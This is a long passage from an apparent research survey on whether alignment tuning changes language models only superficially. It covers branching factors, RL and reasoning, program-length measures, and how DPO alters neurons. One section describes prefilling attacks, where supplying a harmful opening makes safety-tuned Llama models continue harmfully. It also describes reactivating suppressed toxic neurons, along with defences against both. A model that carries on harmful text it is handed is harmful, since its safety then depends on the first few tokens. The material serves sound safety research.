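Comparing tokens by rank can hide a large change in probability. If the base model gives a token a probability of 40% and the tuned model gives it 99%, the token may be the top choice for both. The position then counts as unshifted, even though the base model would usually produce a different token when sampling.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this narrowing with the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among. They calculate it by averaging the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) over the tokens in a response and taking the exponential. An even choice among four tokens gives a branching factor of 4, and a 90–10 split between two gives about 1.4.

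Tuning typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller. At the start of an answer, it could drop by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, 12 options at each step would allow about 250,000 different openings, while 1.2 would allow two or three.

A narrower output distribution can make a model more reliable without teaching it anything new. On MMLU's science and math questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, the Llama 3 70B base model scored 78.0% and its tuned version scored 78.5% under sampling settings that favor likely tokens. When both models sampled from their full distributions, the base model's score fell to 63.5%, while the tuned version's fell only to 75.9%. In this case, tuning seems mainly to have made the model more consistent in giving answers it could already produce.

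Yang and colleagues then had Llama 3 8B Instruct nudge the 70B base model, and the large model's branching factor fell quickly. They take this as evidence that a few stylistic words lead a base model to a narrow set of continuations it learned in pretraining. Some of the narrowing may come from the procedure, though, because nudging intervenes where the base model is least certain. In other experiments, they found that both base and tuned models become more predictable as they continue their own text, even when the prompt is a random string.

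*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) offers another reason to think the paths come from pretraining. It examined tasks that call for random choices, where tuned models tend to settle on one answer. Tendencies in one family's base model predicted which answer a different family's tuned model would settle on.

SFT often narrows a model's output more than preference tuning does, but not always. For OLMo 2 7B, SFT reduced the branching factor on a story-writing task by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13B version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

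In another set of models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, then to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. Iterative DPO narrowed the model less. Yang and colleagues suggest that its fresh samples exposed the model to a wider range of responses. But PPO also trains on fresh samples and narrowed the model as much as ordinary DPO did, so on-policy data can't be the whole explanation.

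### Why a small number of words can matter

Counting shifted tokens doesn't measure how important they are, because each token becomes part of the context for everything after it. In Lin and colleagues' method, the base model is always given the tuned model's text up to the current position. It never has to answer "Which dog breed is the smallest?" by itself, and if it did, it might generate more questions about dogs instead of "Chihuahua". At a rate of 7.8%, a 200-token answer contains about 16 shifted tokens, any of which could change the rest of the answer.

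Supporters of the hypothesis can accept this objection, because their claim is mainly about where a model's abilities come from. If a base model can finish an answer correctly after a borrowed opening, it must already have had the ability. But the objection undermines any argument that tuning changes little *because* few tokens shift, since those few tokens can determine whether the user gets an answer or a list of further questions.

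"Style" is also a misleading description of some of these tokens. Lin and colleagues class "cannot" and "sorry" as stylistic, but these words can determine whether a user gets help with a burglary. A model has to assess the whole request to choose between "Sure" and "Sorry", so a change in one token may depend on much processing. Chen and colleagues' final-layer experiment suggests that the base model's hidden state already contains enough information to recognize openly harmful requests, but recognizing more ambiguous ones could well require more information.

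### Safety that depends on the opening

A model's safety training can fail when it depends on the first few words of the response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this dependence shallow safety alignment. In its tests on 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

These openings make harmful answers less likely even in a model without safety training. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%, because text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore reduce its loss a lot just by making such openings more likely.

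To check whether real training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the same requests. They measured the KL divergence between the tuned and base models' next-token probabilities at each position in these answers. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The tuned model was very unlikely to start a harmful answer, but when given the start of one, it would continue much as the base model would.

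Suppose safety training reduces the chance of a compliant opening to 0.1%, but a compliant opening still leads to a harmful answer 90% of the time. In an ordinary test, the model will look excellent because it gives harmful answers to only 0.09% of harmful requests. If an attacker can supply the opening, the rate rises to 90%. In the experiments, such attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded 42.1% of the time when the attacker supplied five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% when the attacker supplied forty.

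As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training on recovery examples, in which a response begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 of these, with up to 100 harmful tokens before the refusal. To limit other changes, they also trained it on its own earlier answers to harmless requests. The success rates of the same attacks fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, while the model's win rate on an older version of AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

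If a model nearly always opens with a refusal, its own samples can teach it little about recovering from a harmful opening, because they almost never contain one for the judge to penalize. Qi and colleagues had to construct the missing examples, and they note that neither human writers nor models would be likely to naturally produce responses that turn so abruptly from a harmful opening to a refusal.

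They also tested the importance of the opening by protecting it during further training. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they added a penalty for changing the model's probabilities, with a much stronger penalty on the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%. This is more convincing than the KL measurements alone because it shows that protecting those early probabilities preserves much of the model's safety.

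### Why the training stays near the start, and how to extend it

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the concentration of changes in early tokens to autoregressive consistency, their term for a model's tendency to continue whatever kind of text it has begun. In SFT, the upward push on a training token's score is one minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 2%, the push is 0.98. If it gives a later word in the refusal 95%, the push is only 0.05. The model therefore learns very little from the later words, even though the training data includes the entire refusal.

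Lyu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in DPO, whose gradient is built from the same token-level terms. Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each token once a response has begun. In their measurements, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but leveled off at around 50%. At that level, the gradient from each token is still about half its maximum, so the theory probably explains only part of the effect.

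Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue instead, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, while the signal for later tokens weakens as the context grows. Lyu and colleagues' account is more precise because it ties the size of each update to a measurable probability. If either account is right, training on complete refusals alone won't make safety deep.

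Recovery examples may not be enough either. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for strong defenses but not sufficient. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text can also make a model stop refusing when it appears partway through a refusal. With 50 tokens of such text, attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time against a model trained on ordinary refusals and 22.3% of the time against one trained to recover from harmful openings.

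Training the model to recover from harmful text at any point in its response reduced the rate to 3.4%. For each example, the method tried up to 32 positions and trained on the one where the current model was most likely to continue the harmful text. Against harmful openings, this worked about as well as the earlier remedy.

Other proposals have the model check its text as it writes. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, train the model to reassess both the request and its response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The model's internal state at that marker distinguishes harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the response has gone. A tuned model may therefore contain information about harm that it doesn't use when it continues a harmful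 answer.

Preference tuning can also affect more than the opening words of a response, even without recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran DPO on safety pairs ordered from easy to hard. A pair counted as easy if the model's response was more similar to the safe response than to the unsafe one. They trained in three stages and replaced the reference model with the newly trained model after each stage.

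The researchers started from versions of Llama, Qwen and Yi whose safety training others had removed. They also cleaned the public preference data, because GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of SafeRLHF's chosen responses as unsafe. If that figure is accurate, it may help explain why the models in *More is Less* became so unsafe when trained to prefer SafeRLHF's responses to their own.

To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe responses and calculated how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token:

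suppression = log(probability before training) − log(probability after training)

Averaged over tokens 20 to 100 and over the three models, suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. A typical token in that range became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with the staged method. Even standard DPO changed much more than the opening here, so preference tuning doesn't always produce shallow safety.

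The staged method also reduced harmful answers on three benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%, and the average success rate of five kinds of attack from 37.4% to 20.9%. It barely increased refusals of harmless requests. Both methods used the same preference pairs, so the source of the responses can't explain the improvement. But the suppression figures cover only unsafe text, so they don't show how much of the suppression was specific to harmful content.

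## The case that alignment tuning changes more than style

LIMA's evidence came mostly from judges comparing chatbot answers, where style matters a lot. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tasks with right answers. They split the hypothesis into three claims: that a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, that later training mostly teaches style, and that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance on a task. Their results are evidence against all three claims, but the evidence is stronger against some than others.

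### More examples, better answers

They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, starting with 100 examples and going up to about 10,000. The tasks were GSM8K math problems, coding, following precise instructions, and questions that take two steps to answer, such as who the father of a certain singer is when the prompt only describes the singer. Scores kept rising with more examples, roughly along a power law:

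score ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6, raising a score of 30%, for instance, to 48%. The pattern was less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks.

The researchers also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers.

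| Task | Accuracy, LIMA | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o preferred LIMA | GPT-4o preferred task examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In math, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on win rates, including much of the original case for the hypothesis.

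To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training data grew to the full set. They also report that the number of reasoning errors closely tracked total mistakes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they looked for reasoning errors only in wrong answers, so the two counts would tend to fall together anyway.

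The test of the claim about knowledge used 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended, with a direct question and a two-step question about each. Models either learned the events through fine-tuning or saw the relevant event in the prompt. The table shows correct answers out of 100.

| Earlier training | Fine-tuned on events: direct | Fine-tuned on events: two-step | Event in prompt: direct | Event in prompt: two-step |
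|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65 | 37 | 49 | 34 |
| LIMA's examples | not reported | not reported | 58 | 48 |
| Two-step questions | 81 | 55 | 86 | 71 |

The base model got half of the direct questions wrong even when given the relevant fact, so it was probably failing to do the task at all. Training on LIMA's examples partly fixed this. Training on older two-step questions helped much more, but it also taught the model the test's exact answer format.

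These results concern only SFT, since Raghavendra and colleagues didn't test preference tuning. A supporter of the hypothesis could also reasonably reply that the extra examples may have made the models more reliable at reasoning they could already do.

### Lambert's half-disagreement

In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert accepts much of that reply but still calls the hypothesis wrong, because base models trained with reinforcement learning on math problems can learn to write long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He considers such a change "far from 'superficial'". But he also thinks that training mostly amplifies behavior already latent in the base model, a view he calls elicitation. He compares this to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains far more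 speed from a year of adjustments than it gained from the new chassis.

As evidence, he compares two ways of improving a model's math. One project fine-tuned models on up to 14.3 million worked examples, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can reach higher scores. A few thousand problems seem unlikely to teach a model mathematics from scratch. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, though, because in reinforcement learning the model makes many attempts at each problem and learns from all of them.

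So Lambert and the LIMA team mostly agree about where abilities come from. They disagree about whether bringing them out is a small change.

In his textbook, Lambert argues that style matters because the way a text presents information is part of its value. He asked two versions of Tülu 3 70B to explain RLHF. The SFT version wrote four plain paragraphs, and the DPO version gave similar information with numbered lists and bold headings. That example fits the superficial alignment hypothesis quite well. Geng and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that preference tuning can change more than style. In them, preference pairs from two small models clearly improved Tülu 3 8B's math, which is hard to explain by changes in formatting.

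### Does reasoning training add abilities?

The reasoning models Lambert has in mind usually learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. RLVR uses no preference pairs, but its data is strictly on-policy, so it shows what a model can learn from its own attempts.

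Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a test has two problems, and RLVR makes a model much better at the first but stops it from ever solving the second:

| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
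|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is five times as good on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more problems. Yue and colleagues found milder versions of this pattern in math, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt (k = 1), but base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one math test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

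Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely got right, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. In coding, a program has to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by chance.

However, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. The source of training data matters because a teacher can write solutions that the student would practically never sample. In RLVR, if the model never solves a problem, there is no correct solution to reinforce.

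Later studies mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training, and the base model solved every one within 64 attempts. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from and divided each gain into three parts: finishing more answers within the length limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and math tests. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% still fit that description after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. The starting models had already learned to reason at length, which probably left less for RL to add.

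Other experiments did find new abilities, under particular conditions:

- *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled everything its models saw in pretraining. RL raised pass@128 by up to 42%, but only on tasks slightly harder than those in the pretraining data.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models to chain small calculations together. If SFT had included two-part problems, RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. This conflicts with results from Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has.
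- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 above the base model's level in three model families. It did so by adding a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so the new reasoning patterns came from outside.

In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, RL improved separate math skills but left accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

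The evidence favors elicitation for the fairly short training runs and small open models in most of these studies. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would change the result. The answer also depends on what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts, and can't identify the correct one, is of little use to someone who needs the answer. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) object to treating SFT as imitation and RL as discovery. The teacher results support their objection, since imitation expanded what the models could solve and RL often didn't.

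### A few words that aren't just style

The claim that tuning elicits abilities a model already has is also different from the claim that it changes only style. If training doubles a model's score by making good reasoning more common, it has changed more than style, even though the reasoning may not be new.

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the token comparison from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Ordinary chat models agree more and more with base models as an answer goes on. But the share of positions where the reasoning model and a small non-reasoning model preferred different tokens fell to about 20% and then rose to about 30%. A small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout, so size doesn't explain this pattern. Most of the differences were words like "wait" and "perhaps"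 at the start of sentences, which look like style.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much such words matter on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult high school math competition. They paired Qwen3-4B-Base with a version of it trained with RLVR. The base model wrote each solution but took the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions.

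| Who chose the tokens | Problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's top choice wherever the two models differed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the gain. The word "Alright" alone apparently recovered a third, but that figure is rough because the base model's score varied by about two points between runs.

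Imitating the style didn't work. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" where the trained model often did, its score fell to 4.5%. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words. Success seems to have depended on choosing the right word at the right point in the argument.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

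Much of this dispute comes from vague terms, since nobody had said how much training counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a quantity. The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T, δ) = the smallest length(P) for which P scores at least δ on T

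Conditional complexity, C(T, δ | θ), is the same except that the program can use a model's weights θ without counting them toward its length. A program that solves 90% of grade school math problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it would need to interpret English. With a language model available, it might only need to load the model and add a good prompt. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks with high complexity have low conditional complexity given a pretrained model.

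No procedure can find the shortest program in general. The researchers instead built many programs and recorded the length and score of each, which gives an upper limit on the complexity. They used three strategies, which correspond to three older arguments for the hypothesis:

1. **Data.** The program contains some training examples. When it runs, it first fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
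2. **Parameters.** The program contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone has already trained, and attaches it to the model.
3. **Prompts.** The program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and places them before each question.

The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus the size of the data or weights it includes. Standard software libraries don't count toward the length. Ordinary adapter weights count as 16 bits each, and one variant also learns how many bits to use for each weight.

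Examples and prompts take up less space than their normal file size because the program compresses them with the model itself. A token takes up −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gives it. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes up one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 takes up about ten. Text that the model might have written therefore compresses to fewer bits than unfamiliar text from another writer.

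The measure excludes the work of finding the program. Training a small adapter may take hundreds of thousands of examples, but the measure includes only the finished adapter.

### What SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 needed

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested pretrained versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as "use only lowercase". Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems.

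A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32B model to 72.2%. The scripts for prompt-based programs alone take up 3,704 bits. This program was probably prompt-based, in which case only about 80 bytes of it were specific to math. A 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4%. For translation, a half-kilobyte program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

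Reaching a pretrained model's best score could take far more:

| Pretrained model | Task | Best score | Size of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

The last figure is roughly the space needed to store three billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program probably replaces the model completely. If a program can store the training data and repeat the training, the true complexity must be much lower, because the compressed dataset takes up only about four megabytes.

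The researchers then gave their programs the finished versions of the same models, after SFT and the later stages of training. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) now scored little better than programs of that length, and the best scores were higher, at 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. On this account, pretraining makes a good score possible, and later training reduces the information needed to reach it by a factor of hundreds or more.

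Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that some of that reduction occurred because the finished models had already been trained on similar tasks. The later training of both model families included data based on GSM8K's training problems and on IFEval's rules. That training was also large, with about 150 gigabytes of text for SmolLM3, and it moved information into the weights, where the measure no longer counts it.

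### Little information is not the same as only style

The new definition resolves part of the argument with Raghavendra and colleagues. They showed that scores keep rising with more data, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues can agree, because complexity depends on the target score. Half a kilobyte may be enough for 72%, while 95% takes vastly more. But this flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, or how high its score, for the adaptation to count as superficial, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose these thresholds.

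They also reject Chen and colleagues' test, which counted a change as superficial only if a new final layer could recover it. Retraining that layer takes a lot of bits and gives low accuracy on GSM8K, so it is an inefficient way to adapt a model. But Chen and colleagues asked which part of the network has to change, which is a different question from how many bits the change takes. A very short program can change the whole network.

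A short program can also change what a model does, not just how it sounds. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, Olmo 3 7B either often abandoned correct answers when users objected or almost never did, depending on which response in each pair was labeled chosen and which rejected. Swapping those labels takes one line of code in a program that already contains the pairs.

Preference labels carry little information, whatever they train a model to do. If a model wrote both responses in each of 10,000 pairs, a program could recreate the responses by sampling from the model again with the same random seed. Apart from the prompts, it would only have to store which response won, at one bit per pair, or 1.25 kilobytes in total. The labels would take up the same space whether they trained a model to use more headings or to help with burglaries.

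Tuning can also require a great deal of information and change only style. An example would be teaching a model an invented spelling for each of 50,000 words.

So the bit counts support the claim that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs for these tasks, but they aren't evidence that later training is cosmetic. Math, translation and instruction following are also tasks that a program can score. The paper has no task in which a model must weigh honesty against kindness or decide whether a request is harmful, and it avoids calling its models "aligned" to prevent confusion with safety research. It does suggest one use in safety, measuring how much shorter a dangerous task's program becomes once a model's weights are public.

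## What preference tuning changes inside the network

Researchers can directly study how preference tuning changes the computation inside an open model by comparing the network before and after tuning. They can't learn this from the length of an adaptation program.

A network's weights are the parameters that training adjusts, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the values it computes from those weights for a particular prompt. At each token position, the model keeps a list of activations called the hidden state, which every layer reads and adds to. In GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, the list has 1,024 numbers, so each hidden state is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Moving the hidden state in some directions has a recognizable effect, such as making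 insults more likely. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. They first trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's hidden states, then looked for neurons that push the hidden state in the direction the classifier learned. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines when it activates, and a value vector, which it then adds to the hidden state. The 128 value vectors closest to the classifier's direction included several that promoted swear words and insults.

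The researchers then ran DPO on pairs of responses that GPT-2 wrote itself. The chosen response was its ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected one was a continuation that the classifier had steered toward toxicity. On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the weights barely changed, and all of them, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before training.

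The toxic neurons were still there but activated less, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the hidden state away from the toxic neurons' key vectors. Suppose a toxic neuron activates when its match with the hidden state is above zero, and a prompt normally produces a match of 0.5. If 2,000 earlier neurons each lower the match by 0.0003, the match falls by 0.6 to −0.1, and the neuron stays off. To confirm that the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

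Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of the drop in toxicity after DPO. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another as it runs. They set selected neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO, then measured toxicity again with a different scoring tool.

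| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four larger groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in the other models. DPO shifted activations throughout the network, making between 52% and 58% of neurons push less in the toxic direction and the rest push more. Toxicity fell because the decreases outweighed the increases.

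The four larger groups consist of neurons that pushed less toward toxicity after DPO. Patching them roughly matched or exceeded DPO's effect. This isn't very surprising, since together they make up about half the network and exclude every neuron whose change made toxicity worse.

Yang and colleagues reused the pairs GPT-2 had written to tune three larger models, so the data was off-policy for those models. In all four models, the value vectors after tuning had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with their original versions. This is weak evidence that the source of the pairs doesn't matter, because a vector can gain a perpendicular component 14% as long as itself and still have a similarity of 0.99 with its original version.

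### The steering vector argument

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe", because it in effect adds one vector to the model's hidden states.

Their derivation starts from the same geometry as Razin and colleagues' "No" and "Never" example. Let h be the final hidden state, and let e⁺ and e⁻ be the vectors of the chosen and rejected words. The term that makes the probabilities add up to one is the same for both words, so it cancels when we compare them:

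log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h · (e⁺ − e⁻)

Training widens this gap by pushing h in the direction e⁺ − e⁻. Raina and colleagues then propose that the resulting shift is nearly the same for every prompt:

h after DPO ≈ h before DPO + α · v

Here v is a fixed vector and α sets how far the state moves.

The tests mainly used Llama 2 7B. Adding a steering vector to the original model's hidden states improved its alignment scores and reduced toxicity, but adding too much made the text drift off topic. Subtracting a vector from the DPO model's hidden states gradually returned it almost to the original behavior. The shifts for individual prompts had cosine similarities of about 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift.

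The singular values of these shifts measure how much the shifts lie along each of several perpendicular directions. The second value was typically less than a tenth of the first, so one direction dominated. In the upper layers, from about 22 to 30, the shifts had almost no component along the other directions.

### How far the argument goes

The derivation applies to SFT and pretraining as well as DPO. Both push the final hidden state along differences between word vectors, toward the training word and away from a weighted average of all the words. A gradient of this form therefore doesn't show that training can only steer a model, since the same reasoning would imply that pretraining can only steer it too.

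*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out two more limits. For whole responses, the equation is exact only at the position where the chosen and rejected texts first diverge, because after that the model has a different hidden state for each text. The equation also doesn't imply a common direction across examples. If one pair favors "Sorry" over "Sure" and the next favors "Paris" over "London", those two differences need not point the same way.

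The case for a single direction therefore rests on the measurements. *D-STEER* uses "steering vector" both for the difference between two words' vectors, which is the subject of its derivation, and for the average shift in hidden states, which is the subject of its cosine and spectral results. The experiments set β to 1, at least ten times the usual value, and a high β discourages the model from moving far. A cosine similarity of 0.94 also leaves about 12% of each shift's squared length in other directions, where changes specific to a prompt could be.

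Still, a constant shift can do more than it may seem. Suppose a model chooses only between opening with "Sorry" and "Sure", and tuning raises the score of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" by 5 for every prompt:

| Request | Score gap before | Score gap after | Chance of "Sorry" before | Chance of "Sorry" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | −2 | 3 | 12% | 95% |
| Harmful but disguised | −6 | −1 | 0.2% | 27% |
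| Harmless | −8 | −3 | 0.03% | 5% |

The same vector leads the model to refuse one request and help with another because the original model already scored them differently. This fits Chen and colleagues' final-layer experiment, in which the base model's hidden states contained enough information to recognize openly harmful requests.

Raina and colleagues also allow α to vary with the prompt. That makes their account fit more cases but weakens the conclusion that the change is shallow. Computing how far to move for each prompt could require a lot of processing, even if every move is along the same line.

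### Changes in how the network uses information

In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what individual layers contribute in a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO to answer from a supplied document even when it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. For each of the 32 attention layers, which carry information between token positions, they removed the layer's output and measured how the scores of the document's answer and a competing answer changed.

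DPO changed the network considerably. It reversed the average effect of eight layers, and across all 32 it changed the effect by an average of 1.00, enough to multiply the odds of one answer over the other by 2.7. After DPO, eleven layers still lowered the odds of the document's answer.

However, a few added vectors could reproduce much of the result. DPO raised the share of outputs containing the document's answer from 59% to 89%. Zhang and colleagues reached 83% without changing any of the original weights, by adding learned constant vectors at selected points while the model read the prompt. The side effects differed, with the output consisting of exactly the right answer 65% of the time with the vectors and 44% of the time with DPO. The 65% fell to zero when the vectors were also added while the model wrote its output.

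*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) provides clearer evidence against a constant shift. It studies valence, meaning how good or bad a state is. The researchers built a vector from the difference between a model's activations on passages about positive states, such as contentment, and negative ones, such as dread. The model then wrote about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While it processed one of them, the researchers steered its hidden states by adding or subtracting the vector. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

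More positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone. Part of the effect came from the text, which had become more cheerful. But some of it remained when Berg and Kaiser kept the text the same and changed only the stored activations from earlier in the conversation.

They repeated the test on four successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B, using the same text and steering for each. Both effects were small in the base model, grew somewhat after SFT, and rose markedly at the DPO stage to about their final size. The valence vectors built separately from each checkpoint were nearly identical. So the model could already represent valence before DPO, but its choices depended on valence much more after that stage.

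Adding the same vector to every final hidden state couldn't produce this result. It would change the scores of "Zone K7" and "Zone M2" by fixed amounts, regardless of which zone had received the positive steering, and the researchers assigned the zones at random. Some part of the network must have changed how it uses information from earlier in the conversation.

It is less clear that the preference pairs themselves were responsible, because the test covers only one model family and the DPO stage also introduced new data. Training the SFT checkpoint on only the chosen responses would show whether the contrast within pairs was necessary.

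### Where the change is

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, tried to find which layers matter most. He copied one layer's hidden states from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into the corresponding base model, then measured how much more the base model favored the chosen response in each of 80 HH-RLHF pairs. The effect was largest in the middle layers, around 8 and 9 of 16. Four directions were enough to reproduce nearly the whole effect at layer 9.

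This is limited evidence about preference tuning, because the Instruct model had also gone through SFT. A hidden state also includes whatever earlier layers added to it, so a peak in the middle layers doesn't show that the weights changed most there. Chaudhury also ran a regression to predict the effect from how far each layer's activations had moved. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative. Larger shifts at that layer went with smaller gains, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is responsible for the improvement.

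The studies differ on where in the network preference tuning makes its changes. *D-STEER* finds the simplest pattern in the upper layers, Chaudhury finds the largest effects in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues find small changes throughout the network. The studies used different models and measured different things, so more than one of them could be right.

### Sparse updates and the source of the data

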